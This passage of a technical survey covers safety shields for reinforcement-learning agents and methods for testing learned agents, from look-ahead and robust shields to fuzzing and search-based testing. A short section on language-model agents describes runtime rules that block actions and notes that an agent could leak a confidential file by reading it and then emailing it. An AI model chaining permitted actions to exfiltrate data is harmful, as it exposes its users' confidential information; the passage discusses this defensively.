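A shield that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead can let the agent enter a state from which it cannot avoid harm later. Jansen and colleagues' ten-step shield for Pac-Man could not stop ghosts from surrounding the agent. It raised the share of games won only from 1 to 7 per cent with three ghosts and left it at zero with four. The shields that Giacobbe and colleagues applied to 31 Atari games also have bounded look-ahead, so they give no assurance about dangers beyond it.

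In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) built an environment called crossroads to study this problem. The agent chooses between two roads at the start and follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives more reward but can lead to an unsafe state. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, the trained agent chose the risky road, and 40.1 per cent of its episodes were unsafe, the same share as without a shield. With a look-ahead of 100 steps or more, it took the safe road and had no unsafe episodes, but its average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

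In another of their environments, an agent collected rewards near a gravity well that could pull it in. As the look-ahead grew from 6 to 200 steps, the share of unsafe episodes gradually fell from 47.1 to 1.5 per cent, and the average reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

A shield with a short horizon can miss a trap, but a designer cannot solve this by choosing a very long one. If the horizon is so long that a violation is nearly certain whatever the agent does, the shield has little basis for choosing between actions. Jansen and colleagues add that errors in a learned model accumulate as the horizon grows. A longer horizon therefore makes the shield more dependent on the model's accuracy.

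### Learning the model from recorded runs

When a model is inaccurate or missing, one option is to learn one from the agent's experience. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* reduces each recorded run to the details that matter for safety, such as the type of floor and whether a pit is next to the agent. An algorithm arranges the runs in a tree, with a branch wherever two runs differ, and counts how often the agent followed each branch. It then merges points in the tree if what followed them was statistically similar. The merged tree is an MDP whose probabilities come from the counts.

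The learned model has gaps wherever the agent has not yet tried an action. During training, the method treats an untried action as harmless, because blocking it would prevent the agent from learning about it. The proposed final shield instead treats untried actions as violations.

They tested the method on 24 slippery grid worlds, training for 30,000 episodes and repeating each experiment 30 times. In eight of the worlds, the direct route to the goal ran past pits. The shield made almost no difference in the three smallest. In the fourth, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, roughly half as many as unshielded agents needed. In the two largest, unshielded agents never learned to reach the goal consistently. But in the largest, the number of violations varied widely between shielded agents at the end of training, perhaps because some of the learned models had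 missed something relevant to safety. In another group of eight worlds, where the pits were further from the best route, the shield made little difference.

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* uses a similar method, but assumes that the agent's and the environment's actions together determine the result. The method merges two situations only if long enough stretches of recorded behaviour support the match, to avoid drawing conclusions from too little data. Merging lets the shield block an action that the agent has never tried in the current situation if that action ended badly in a similar one.

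Across seven test environments, training with this shield produced the fewest undesired episodes on average. In the car-racing task, it produced about 77 per cent fewer than training without a shield. The effect on the trained agents was mixed. The share of safe test episodes rose from 57 to 100 per cent in a taxi task but fell from 80 to 73 per cent in a grid world with a second robot, where the researchers suspect the shield had blocked some useful exploration.

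With either method, the guarantee applies to the learned model, and it carries over to the real environment only if the model is good enough. The dynamic-shielding paper proves that its shield becomes safe in the limit, provided that the agent eventually explores every action the shield permits and that episodes are long enough to reach every state. The proof does not guarantee safety after any particular number of episodes.

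### Allowing for uncertainty in the probabilities

A learned probability is an estimate, and a shield that treats it as exact may permit actions that are too risky. Suppose the robot has made 100 careful crossings of the dry ledge and fallen once. The estimated risk is 0.01, but the upper end of a standard 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.054. A shield that used the upper end would block careful movement at a threshold of 0.05. After 1,000 crossings and ten falls, the upper end would be only about 0.018, and the shield would permit careful movement.

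Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build their robust shield this way. They draw samples for every state and action, compute an interval for each probability, and keep the agent within its violation budget even if every true probability is the worst value in its interval. All the intervals have to be right at once, so each must be wider than in the ledge example. They proved that, with a confidence chosen in advance, every policy the shield permits keeps the probability of a violation in the real environment below the limit.

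The proof also assumes that the designer knows either which outcomes are possible or a minimum probability for every possible outcome. Without this knowledge, no number of samples can show whether an outcome that has never occurred is impossible or merely rare.

The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. The robust shields met the required safety level. Shields that treated the estimates as exact often missed it when there were few or moderately many samples, although their agents often earned high rewards. Agents with robust shields earned less when there were few samples and caught up as the number increased. In one version of Pac-Man, small samples left so much uncertainty that the researchers could not construct a robust shield. The safety measurements were fairly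 rough, with 15 test episodes per configuration and three random seeds, so the proof is stronger evidence for the method than the experiments are.

The samples came from a simulator, where trying every dangerous action takes only computing time. They also describe the environment as it was when they were collected. If the robot made all its crossings on a dry floor, even a million of them would produce a narrow interval around 0.01 that doesn't account for a wet floor.

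Brorholt and colleagues address the case where the agent must collect its data in the real environment. Their method assumes that the designer knows which outcomes each action can have, but not how likely they are. The agent starts training under a cautious shield. Every 1,000 episodes, the method updates the probability intervals from the agent's experience and computes a new shield.

A cautious shield can prevent an agent from learning that an action is safe enough to allow. Suppose the interval for an action's risk runs from 10 to 30 per cent, and the limit is 20. A cautious shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, so the agent gathers no more data about it and the interval never narrows, even if the true risk is 10 per cent. An optimistic shield would use the lower figure and permit the action. Brorholt and colleagues mostly kept the cautious shield, but in 5 per cent of steps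 the agent explored by picking at random from all actions, including those the shield would block. This helped agents find better routes in two of the five test environments, but it means training has no safety guarantee.

In the gravity-well environment, an unshielded agent ended with 99.2 per cent unsafe episodes. With the adaptive shield, about 4 per cent were unsafe, similar to the result with a shield given the true probabilities, although the agent earned less than half as much reward. The method did worse in an aircraft task, where the agent had to avoid another plane that changed altitude at random. There, 8.3 per cent of episodes were unsafe, above the 5 per cent threshold. The agent had found an imperfect route early and flown it often, which narrowed the intervals along it. Less familiar routes had wider intervals and looked more dangerous, so the shield kept the agent on the route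 it knew. Most of the time, no action met the threshold, and the shield allowed only those close to the safest.

The guarantee for the finished agent depends on how the method computes the intervals. Only one of the several ways Brorholt and colleagues tried gives a statistical guarantee from a finite amount of data. It needed more data than the others, and its estimates were sometimes not precise enough. Their default version approaches the true probabilities as data accumulate, but has no guarantee for any finite amount of data. Even with correct intervals, risks can add up over a run because the shield does not keep track of earlier ones.

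### Repairing the specification

The methods described so far change the model's numbers or its list of states. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that instead changes the logical rules from which a program computes the shield. These rules consist of assumptions about what the environment will do and requirements that the agent must meet as long as the assumptions hold.

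One example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water gets high and must stay off after methane appears, because running it could cause an explosion. The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two requirements conflict, and the original shield has no defined behaviour.

A separate component watches for events that break an assumption. When it detects one, the system pauses the agent and weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened. A second program then checks whether the agent can still meet all the requirements. If it cannot, the system weakens the requirements as well and computes a new shield. In the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping after high water only if there is no methane.

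The researchers trained agents while the assumptions held and then tested them in environments that violated one. In the mine, a fixed shield enforcing both requirements worked throughout training and failed in every test. The agent with the repairable shield complied in every test and earned about the same reward. The researchers also tested agents in the submarine game Seaquest, making oxygen run out twice as fast once it fell to a certain level. Fixed shields based on the original oxygen rule almost always failed. The repairable shield kept the submarine from running out of oxygen and dropped only the goals that the agent could no longer achieve safely, such as reaching a diver at a certain depth.

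Georgescu and colleagues proved that a repaired specification fits the event that triggered the repair and that the agent can meet it from its current state. But the repaired requirements may be weaker than the designer's originals, and the experiments counted an agent as successful if it met the repaired ones. In the mine, for example, water may now stay high while methane is present. To ensure that the agent could always eventually clear the water, the researchers had to add another assumption, that periods without methane keep recurring.

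The method repairs the rules only after an assumption has failed, and the repair takes time that a mine pump may have but a drone in flight may not. The researchers say that frequent repairs or large specifications could make the process too slow. The method also would not detect the wet floor, because a rule about possible outcomes already counts a fall from the ledge as possible, and more frequent falls would not break it.

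### Agents built on language models

Some agents use a large language model to choose actions such as running a command, editing a file or sending an email. Their environment includes websites, office software and other people's replies, and nobody has a full model of it. Developers can instead check each action against a list of rules. In AgentSpec (2025), a rule language by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, each rule has a trigger event, conditions to check, and a response, such as stopping the action or asking the user for approval.

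These rules need no environment model, but they do not look ahead. For the water tank, a program considered everything that could follow and worked out that the valve must not open when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Someone writing a rule has to work out such limits without that program.

Harm can also result from a series of actions that each look acceptable. An agent with permission to read a confidential file and to send email could leak the file by doing one after the other. A developer who foresees this can write a rule that blocks outgoing email once the agent has opened the file. Such rules can guarantee at most that the agent will not do what they forbid, so whether the remaining actions are safe depends on which harms the developer foresaw.

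## What a safety test of a learned agent consists of

A test can reveal that a shield's model is wrong to assume a dry floor, because the tester runs the agent and observes the outcome. The shield cannot detect this error itself. The test reveals the error only if it includes a wet floor, so a test in a simulator that has only dry floors would miss it too.

### Test cases, oracles and verdicts

A test case sets the situation in which the agent starts. The tester runs the policy from there and records a trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and rewards that follows. An oracle is a rule that judges the trajectory, and its judgement, pass or fail, is the verdict. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

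$$O(x,\pi) = TC(\mathrm{exec}(x,\pi)) \in \{0,1\}$$

where $x$ is the test case, $\pi$ the policy, $\mathrm{exec}(x,\pi)$ the trajectory, and $TC$ a criterion that gives 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. For the ledge robot, a test case could be "the robot stands on the ledge", with an oracle that fails any run containing a fall.

A safety property makes a simple oracle because any violation shows up in a finite run. The tester mainly has to decide how long to run the test, since a test that is too short may end before a violation occurs.

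An oracle can miss harms that its rule does not cover. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) compared two kinds of oracle for robots that act on camera images and written instructions. One checked the final state, such as whether an object had ended up in its container, and largely overlooked failures that did not change this state. The other used metamorphic relations, which are rules for how behaviour should change when the tester alters the task in a known way. It detected a wider range of failures, especially in the quality of the robot's movements, but each oracle caught some that the other missed. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a metamorphic relation, that a spaceship landing under stronger gravity should use more thrust. Breaking this rule reveals a fault, but an agent can follow it and still land unsafely.

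Judging performance is harder, because the tester rarely knows the best possible score. In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) recorded an agent's safety tests and used the data to train a second agent, the challenger. Wherever the challenger earned more reward, the first agent could have done better. They also argue that an agent is close to the best possible if its challenger cannot beat it, but a poorly trained challenger would also fail to beat it.

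### Tests that no agent could pass

A test that no agent could pass is invalid, because failing it gives no information about the agent. For example, a robot that starts a test in mid-fall will fail whatever its policy, but a count of failures would include this one like any other.

*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) measured how often test tasks are impossible to complete safely. It generated sets of 10,000 tasks in which an agent had to cross a grid without touching lava, and used a separate planning program to look for a safe route in each. On average, about 6,815 of the tasks had none. An agent that planned with an accurate model solved all the others, so counting every failure against it would have given a failure rate of 68 per cent, even though it had made no mistakes. In a simulation of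 aircraft avoiding collisions, only about 25 in 10,000 tasks were impossible.

Betten and colleagues checked validity by having other agents attempt each test. They trained more than 100 policies for each of four small Atari-style games and accepted a test if at least one policy in a selected group passed it. This confirmed about 40 to 90 per cent of the generated tests as valid, depending on the game and the generator. A better policy might have passed some of the rest, but the researchers suspect that many were impossible.

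### From a verdict to a frequency

If the robot starts on the wet ledge and moves carefully, it falls in one run out of five, so the verdict from a single run depends largely on chance. The randomness can come from the environment, the policy or the simulator.

In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) studied three systems, each with a different source of randomness. A lift controller used a randomised algorithm to assign lifts to passengers, a wheeled robot ran in a simulator whose timing and physics calculations varied slightly between runs, and a robot arm's policy turned random noise into movements. Valle and colleagues cite work by Amini and others on autonomous driving, where this kind of variation affected more than two thirds of the generated tests in some set-ups.

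Switching simulators can also change a test's verdict. In an example from *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), a lane-keeping system drove the same road in three simulators, failing in two and passing in the third.

Testers deal with randomness by running each test several times and reporting how often the agent fails. A few runs give only a rough estimate. If a robot falls in two runs out of ten, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability of falling is about 3 to 56 per cent.

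A tester can also fix the randomness. Betten and colleagues include a seed in each test case, a number that determines every random draw in the simulator, and make the policy always choose its most likely action. The test then has the same result every time, so a developer can replay a failure exactly. But it covers only one sequence of random events. About one seed in five would make the careful robot fall from the wet ledge, so the tester would need to try many seeds and would again be measuring how often the robot falls.

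When outcomes are random, a test can also be partly invalid. No policy can pass the wet-ledge test every time, because even careful movement fails with probability 0.2. A robot that falls in about 20 per cent of runs is doing as well as possible, while one that falls in about half is moving fast and could do better. The tester therefore has to compare the observed failure rate with the lowest rate any policy could achieve.

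### Why tests start close to danger

If a failure has probability $p$ in each run, the chance of missing it in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. To see it at least once with probability $c$, the tester needs

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)}$$

runs. On the wet floor, the shielded robot falls in 0.002 of the episodes that begin at Start. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fall, the tester needs 1,497 episodes. If the robot begins on the ledge, where the probability is 0.2, 14 are enough. Most episodes from Start end at the goal without the robot ever reaching the ledge.

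The tester can place the robot on the ledge by setting the simulator's state or by choosing the robot's first action. Choosing the shortcut puts the robot on the ledge every time, and the policy can take over from there. Gross and colleagues note that most simulators do not let a tester set starting conditions such as altitude and fuel, and their tool adds this ability.

Valle and colleagues took long tests that had ended in failure and removed events that were not needed to cause the failure. The shorter tests often reproduced it more reliably, because they contained fewer random events that could change the outcome.

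A test that starts the robot at the ledge measures how often it falls from there, which is 0.2. To find how often it falls in normal operation, the tester has to multiply that rate by the probability of reaching the ledge, 0.01.

### Searching for boundary states

Real environments do not come with a list of dangerous states, so a tester has to find them. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano Córdoba et al., 2022) presented an early testing framework that does this by searching a simulator, without needing an environment model.

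A state is bad if every policy eventually reaches an unsafe state from it with probability 1. For example, a robot that has slipped off a ledge but not yet hit the ground is in a bad state. A boundary state is not bad, but at least one action there can lead to a bad state. An agent that starts in a boundary state can still avoid an unsafe state, so its choice of action matters.

To find these states, the framework searches for a way to complete the task without using the agent. It uses depth-first search with backtracking, which follows one sequence of actions until it reaches an unsafe state, then goes back a step and tries a different action. If every action from a state has failed, it goes back another step. The search ends when it reaches the goal, and the successful run is called the reference trace. The boundary states are the states on this trace where the search tried an action that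 led to a dead end.

In the paper's small example, the search visits ten states after the starting state. It backtracks from six of them and finds a four-action route to the goal. Two states on the route have an action that leads to a dead end, so these are the boundary states.

If an action's outcome is random, the search has to try the action several times before giving up on it. Tappler and colleagues calculate the number of repetitions with the formula above:

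$$\mathrm{rep}(c,p) = \frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)}$$

Here $p$ is the smallest probability of any possible outcome, and $c$ is the required confidence. For $p = 0.1$ and $c = 0.9$, the result is 21.9, so the search needs 22 repetitions of each action in each state. The tester has to know or estimate $p$. The confidence applies to each rare outcome separately. If ten actions each have an outcome with probability 0.1, 22 repetitions of each action have only about a 35 per cent chance of revealing all ten outcomes.

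The search would probably miss the ledge in the robot example, because if it tried the corridor first, it would reach the goal with probability 0.99 and stop. The method works better when a wrong action reliably ends in failure, as when a character jumps into a pit. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) criticizes the framework more broadly for depending on finding a reference trace that completes the task and has boundary states leading to all the unsafe states. In a complex environment, the framework may miss safety problems away from that trace.

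### Three test suites and their results in a video game

Tappler and colleagues build three kinds of test suite from the boundary states. Each test replays a fixed sequence of actions and then runs the agent's policy for a set number of steps. The test fails if the agent reaches an unsafe state during those steps.

| Suite | Where the policy takes over | Tests per boundary state |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | at the boundary state | 1 |
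| Interval | at the boundary state and up to $m$ steps before or after it on the reference trace | $2m+1$ |
| Action coverage | after every possible sequence of $k$ actions, starting $k$ steps before the boundary state | $n^k$, if the agent has $n$ actions |

Simple and interval tests start from states on the reference trace, which reaches the goal, so there is at least one way to pass them. An action-coverage test can leave the trace, so it may be impossible to pass. The framework rejects a test as invalid if its opening actions end the episode every time the test runs. It can still accept a test whose opening actions put the agent in a bad state without ending the episode.

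The framework was tested on agents that played *Super Mario Bros.*, where the player runs and jumps through a level with pits and enemies. The agents earned reward for moving right, lost some for taking time, and lost a large amount for dying. The agents differed in the actions they could take. The smallest set allowed only running fast and jumping to the right, while the largest also included running slowly and pressing up or down.

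The main results come from agents trained for 80,000 episodes. Training took several days on a computing cluster, but the search for a reference trace took a few minutes on a laptop. Each safety test ran ten times, with the policy in control for 40 steps.

The agent with the largest action set failed about 38 per cent of the simple tests, and the one with the smallest failed 10 per cent. The tests started in dangerous places, so these figures do not measure how often the agents died in normal play. Every agent committed safety violations in every test suite.

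The results for the agent with the largest action set also show why it helps to test around a boundary state. At two boundary states, the interval tests found violations that the simple tests had missed. The agent had the fewest problems at the early boundary states, which it had explored most during training.

Across all agents, test suites and four stages of training, the correlation between failures and average reward was −0.7, so agents that earned more reward tended to fail less often. Some correlation was likely because dying reduced an agent's reward and ended the episode. Reward was still not a reliable guide to safety, since the safest of the agents trained for 20,000 episodes earned the least reward.

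In another experiment, agents received rewards for progress less often, which made the penalty for dying larger by comparison. After 20,000 episodes, these agents did worse than normally rewarded agents in all but one of the safety comparisons, although the researchers had expected the change to make them safer. Chance also affected the test results. At one boundary state, the simple suite produced a failure, but a larger suite that included the same test produced none.

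Agents trained on the game's second level did considerably worse than those trained on the first. The second level had more boundary states, and at several of them even the agent with the smallest action set failed almost every time.

### Finding a similar frontier by analysis

A boundary state resembles the edge of a shield's winning region, but the two methods treat chance differently. In the safety game, a state is dangerous if the environment can force a violation. In the testing framework, a state is bad only if a violation is certain under every policy. Both definitions can be expressed using the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve. A state is dangerous if this probability is above 0, and bad if it is 1. On the dry floor, the robot's states compare as follows:

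| State | Lowest probability of a fall | Dangerous in the safety game | Bad in the testing framework | Boundary state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0 | no | no | no |
| Start | 0.0001 | yes | no | no |
| Ledge | 0.01 | yes | no | yes |
| Fall | 1 | yes | yes | no |

The search keeps a state if at least one outcome leads to the goal, while the safety game rejects a state if even one outcome can lead to a violation. If every action has only one possible outcome, the dangerous states and the bad states are the same. The two methods should also find a similar frontier in a game where the same jump almost always has the same result.

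The search samples outcomes and finds boundary states along a single route. The algorithm that computes a shield works backwards from every unsafe state and finds all the boundary states, but it needs a model of the environment.

This kind of analysis can also help a tester choose where to test. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) ranks states by how much the choice of action affects safety. The method calculates the risk of each action as a probabilistic shield does, then takes the difference in risk between the riskiest and safest actions. For the robot on a dry floor, this difference is 0.09 on the ledge and 0.0099 at Start, so the tester would check the ledge first. The method then looks up the policy's choices in the highest-ranked states, removes the other actions there from the model, and recalculates the ranking.

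In a grid world with slippery tiles and lava, the method classified 145 states as safe and 51 as unsafe after looking up a policy's choice in only 33 of the 196 states. Without the ranking, it had to look up the choice in almost all of them.

Pranger and colleagues also tested drone policies designed for five levels of wind. They required at least a 95 per cent probability of avoiding buildings and staying within the permitted area. They separated states where no policy could meet this requirement from those where the tested policy was at fault. At the three lowest wind levels, the policies were safe in every state where a policy could be safe. At the two highest, they were unsafe in 15 and 775 states where a better policy would have been safe.

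Like a shield's guarantee, these results hold only as far as the model is accurate.

A shield can also use search to find its frontier. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe and Kroening (2021) built shields for Atari games without writing a model of each game. They used the emulator, the program that runs the game, to explore what could happen over a limited number of future steps.

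## How search methods find failures, and how well they do

The search for boundary states follows one route through the environment. Most other search methods vary each test's starting situation, such as the positions of nearby cars, and let the policy act from there. They use the result of each test to choose the next one. Random testing, which draws every test independently, is the natural baseline because a guided search is useful only if it finds more failures than random testing for the same effort.

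### Mutating promising tests

Fuzzing makes new tests by mutating earlier ones, which means changing them slightly. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, applied it to trained agents. Their tool starts with a pool of random starting states and repeats three steps for hours:

1. Pick a starting state from the pool, favouring those where a small change makes a large difference to the reward.
2. Mutate it and run the policy from there.
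3. Record the test if it ends in a crash. Otherwise, add it to the pool if it earned less reward than the original or produced an unfamiliar sequence of states.

A "crash" here is any outcome that the oracle counts as a failure, such as a collision or a fall. The tool measures the sensitivity of a starting state $s$ as

$$\frac{|r(s) - r(s+\Delta)|}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

where $r(s)$ is the total reward of the run from $s$ and $\Delta$ is a small random change. Low reward serves as a sign that the agent is getting close to failure, which works only if the reward function penalises near misses. To recognise unfamiliar runs, the tool fits a probability distribution to the state sequences it has already seen and looks for sequences with a low probability.

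MDPFuzz changes only the starting state because a change partway through a run could create a scene that would never occur. Pang and colleagues also found that a few bad decisions rarely cause a crash. In 1,000 runs of a driving simulator, they forced the car to steer hard left or right at random moments. Changing 1 per cent of the decisions caused no collisions, while changing half caused collisions in only 11.5 per cent of runs. In 12-hour tests, MDPFuzz found 598 crashes across five models, some of them trained by methods other than reinforcement learning.

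In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) repeated these experiments and found serious bugs in the original code. In one task, the program mutated the final states of earlier runs instead of their starting states. After they fixed the bugs, a simpler version that did not check for unfamiliar runs found more crashes in three of the four original tasks.

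They then rewrote the tool and tried it on seven tasks, with 5,000 tests each. The simpler version always found at least as many crashes as the full one, and both beat random testing in six tasks. In all tasks but one, the full version spent more time judging novelty than running tests. Reward and sensitivity were therefore useful guides, unlike this measure of novelty.

### Looking for different kinds of failure

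A search guided by reward can find many versions of the same failure. Other methods try to avoid this by rewarding variety.

CureFuzz, introduced in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025), measures novelty with two neural networks. One stays fixed, while the other learns to predict the fixed network's output for the situations tested so far. The predictions are worse for unfamiliar situations, so CureFuzz treats a test with a large prediction error as novel.

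Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared MDPFuzz and CureFuzz with three other methods:

- Quality-diversity search sorts tests by how the agent behaved and looks for the worst result of each kind. For a spacecraft that has to land, the kinds might be combinations of speed and angle at touchdown. Someone has to choose these features for every new task.
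- The generative method uses a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into examples like those it was trained on. The model first learns what ordinary tests look like. Further training then favours tests that end in unfamiliar states.
- SeqDivFuzz stops a test early if the run looks too much like previous ones, which leaves more time for other tests.

### One search from start to finish

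*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes STARLA, which uses a genetic algorithm. STARLA keeps a population of episodes, each written as a list of states and actions. It combines and mutates the best episodes, and repeats this over several generations.

One of its test tasks was Cart-Pole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. An episode counted as a failure if the cart moved more than 2.4 units from the centre and ran off its track.

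**Encoding.** STARLA first groups states that look alike to the agent. It uses the agent's Q-values, where $Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$. STARLA divides each Q-value by a chosen width $d$ and rounds the result up to a whole number:

$$g_a(s) = \lceil Q(s,a)/d \rceil$$

Two states belong to the same group if these whole numbers match for every action, which means that their Q-values for each action fall into the same interval of width $d$. With $d = 1$, this reduced about 250,000 recorded states to 1,035 groups. STARLA can then describe each episode with 1,035 zeros and ones that show which groups the episode visited.

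**Fitness.** A random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, learns to predict failures from these descriptions. The researchers used 2,111 episodes, some from the agent's training and some from random tests, and held back 30 per cent to check the predictions. The forest classified 97 per cent of these correctly. Accuracy fell to 63 per cent when the groups of states were very small, and to 77 per cent when there were only four large groups.

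STARLA looks for episodes with low values on three measures: the total reward, the predicted probability that the episode is safe, and the agent's certainty. Certainty is the average gap between the probabilities of the chosen action and the next most likely one. A search for low reward alone could miss a speeding car that earns a high reward just before it crashes. When the agent is uncertain, a small change in the situation can easily change its action.

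**Crossover and mutation.** STARLA begins its search with 1,500 episodes from random starting states. In most generations, it combines two episodes that pass through the same group of states. Suppose the cart drifts to the right and recovers in one episode, but runs off the track in another. If both episodes contain a state from the same group, STARLA can join the beginning of the safe one to the end of the failed one. It doesn't run the new episode in the simulator at this stage, so the episode may not be one that could really happen.

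Mutation changes one state slightly, for example by tilting the pole further, and runs the agent from there. After each generation, STARLA keeps the episodes that do best on each measure. It stops after at most ten generations.

Finally, STARLA replays the most promising episodes with the real agent. If the agent chooses a different action from the one in the episode, STARLA replaces what the agent observes with the recorded state, and discards the episode if the agent still chooses differently. The researchers argue that the recorded and actual states are usually similar and that real sensors are noisy too. Even so, some of the failures may occur only if the agent misjudges its state.

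In Cart-Pole, STARLA found an average of 2,367 failures over 20 searches, while random testing found 1,789 with the same budget of 5,441 episodes. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the averages were 466 and 390. Counting the initial random episodes towards the budget reduced STARLA's lead to 25 per cent in Cart-Pole and 11 per cent in Mountain Car.

Fewer than half of the Cart-Pole episodes that STARLA ran were real failures, so the forest's high accuracy apparently did not hold for the episodes the search assembled. Failures were also easy to find, since about a third of random episodes ended in one. The reward function gave the agent little incentive to stay on the track. The researchers acknowledge that random testing might find more failures than STARLA in simple environments with fast simulations, because it can run many more episodes in the same time.

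The failures can still be informative. Simple decision trees trained on them produced rules that describe when the agent fails. One rule describes a cart near the right edge with its pole leaning sharply to the right. The agent can keep the pole from falling only by pushing the cart right, which takes the cart off the track.

### Predicting failures before running a test

When each simulation is slow, a tester can use a surrogate model, a fast program that predicts the result. INDAGO, introduced by Biagiola and Tonella (2023) in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, trains a neural network on the agent's training log to predict from a starting situation whether the agent will fail. It then searches for situations with a high predicted probability of failure and runs only the final choices in the simulator.

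INDAGO triggered an average of 3 failures in a parking task, 12 with a simulated humanoid and 10 in a driving task. Replaying situations from training triggered 1, 1 and 2. The agents could handle the situations INDAGO had found after more training on them, which confirmed that the tests were possible to pass. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) describes a later version that also searches for situations that differ from one another.

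Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, criticise earlier evaluations of this kind for two reasons. The first is that training logs go out of date, because an agent may fail in a situation early in training and later learn to handle it. When they reran recorded situations with the fully trained agents, the result changed in 2 per cent of situations in the parking task, 8 per cent in the humanoid task and 10 per cent in the driving task. In the parking task, more than half of the recorded failures became passes. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because they reran each situation only once.

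Xu and colleagues also object that searches often start from recorded failures and may simply find them again. In the driving task, one search found an average of 36.8 failures in 50 tests, but 33.0 of them were exact copies of failures in the training log. Xu and colleagues therefore counted only new failures. Their definition is generous, because a situation counts as new if any of its numbers differs after rounding to four decimal places.

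Their own tool, DreamTest, learns a world model, a neural network that predicts step by step what the agent will do and how the environment will respond. For each starting situation $c$, it imagines $K$ complete episodes and calculates a failure score:

$$s(c) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_t q_{k,t}\, f_{k,t}$$

Here $q_{k,t}$ is the predicted probability that imagined episode $k$ ends at step $t$, and $f_{k,t}$ is the failure prediction for that step. The score does not have to be an accurate probability, because DreamTest uses it only to rank situations. Halving the length of the imagined episodes made the predictions worse in all three tasks.

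Each method could run 50 tests in the simulator. The best version of DreamTest found an average of 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 with the humanoid and 12.2 in driving. Its strongest competitors found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, although the difference for the humanoid was not statistically significant. These figures slightly overstate DreamTest's advantage, because different search algorithms worked best in different tasks and a tester would not know in advance which to use. In the driving task, DreamTest found only 3.8 new failures when it used a genetic algorithm.

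DreamTest also needs a detailed log of the agent's training, and its best results came from using ten world models together, each of which took between 20 minutes and an hour to train. That training time is reasonable if each test ties up a real robot, but not if the simulator can run thousands of tests in the meantime.

### Six methods with twelve hours each

In the same experiments, MDPFuzz found less than one new failure on average in parking and driving, and at most four with the humanoid. With only fifty tests, it had little chance to build up a useful pool. Kang and colleagues instead ran each method for 12 hours and repeated every run five times.

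Kang and colleagues tested agents on Mountain Car, a two-legged robot called BipedalWalker, and the driving simulator CARLA. The agents were fairly reliable, failing 1.1, 1.6 and 7.2 per cent of random tests respectively. To exclude impossible tests, they trained or obtained a second policy for each task and counted a failure only if that policy passed the same test. This also excludes real failures that both policies share.

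The table gives the average number of unique crashes. For MDPFuzz, the researchers used the updated version from the replication study.

| Method | Mountain Car | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| Quality-diversity search | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| Generative method | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
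| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

Two crashes count as different if their starting states or trajectories differ even slightly, so these counts can include the same fault in the policy more than once. Some of the crashes are also not safety violations. In Mountain Car, a "crash" means that the car did not reach the top within 200 steps, and in CARLA it includes failing to reach the destination in time.

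MDPFuzz came first in all three environments, but its lead in CARLA is uncertain. Its standard deviation across the five runs there was 55 per cent of the average, or about 160 crashes. The standard deviation was 68 per cent for quality-diversity search, or about 133 crashes, and only 4.5 per cent for random testing. A single run in CARLA could easily produce a different ranking.

Random testing did well in the simpler environments because it spent no time choosing tests. In BipedalWalker, it ran about 445,000 tests in 12 hours, and 1.8 per cent of them revealed a crash. Quality-diversity search had a higher crash rate, 5.6 per cent, but it ran only about 132,000 tests in the same time and so found fewer crashes overall.

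In CARLA, a random test took about 18 seconds, so the time spent choosing tests hardly mattered, and all six methods ran roughly 1,900 to 2,400 tests. Their results differed because of test quality, with crash rates of 6.6 per cent for random testing, 9.0 per cent for quality-diversity search and 15.2 per cent for MDPFuzz.

CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz also discard tests from their pools quickly, so in the two simpler environments they ran out of tests to mutate before the 12 hours were over. The generative method was slow because it needed many attempts to find a crash. In Mountain Car, it needed nearly 1,000 attempts per crash on average, while the best mutation methods needed about one mutation.

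### Many crashes or many kinds of crash

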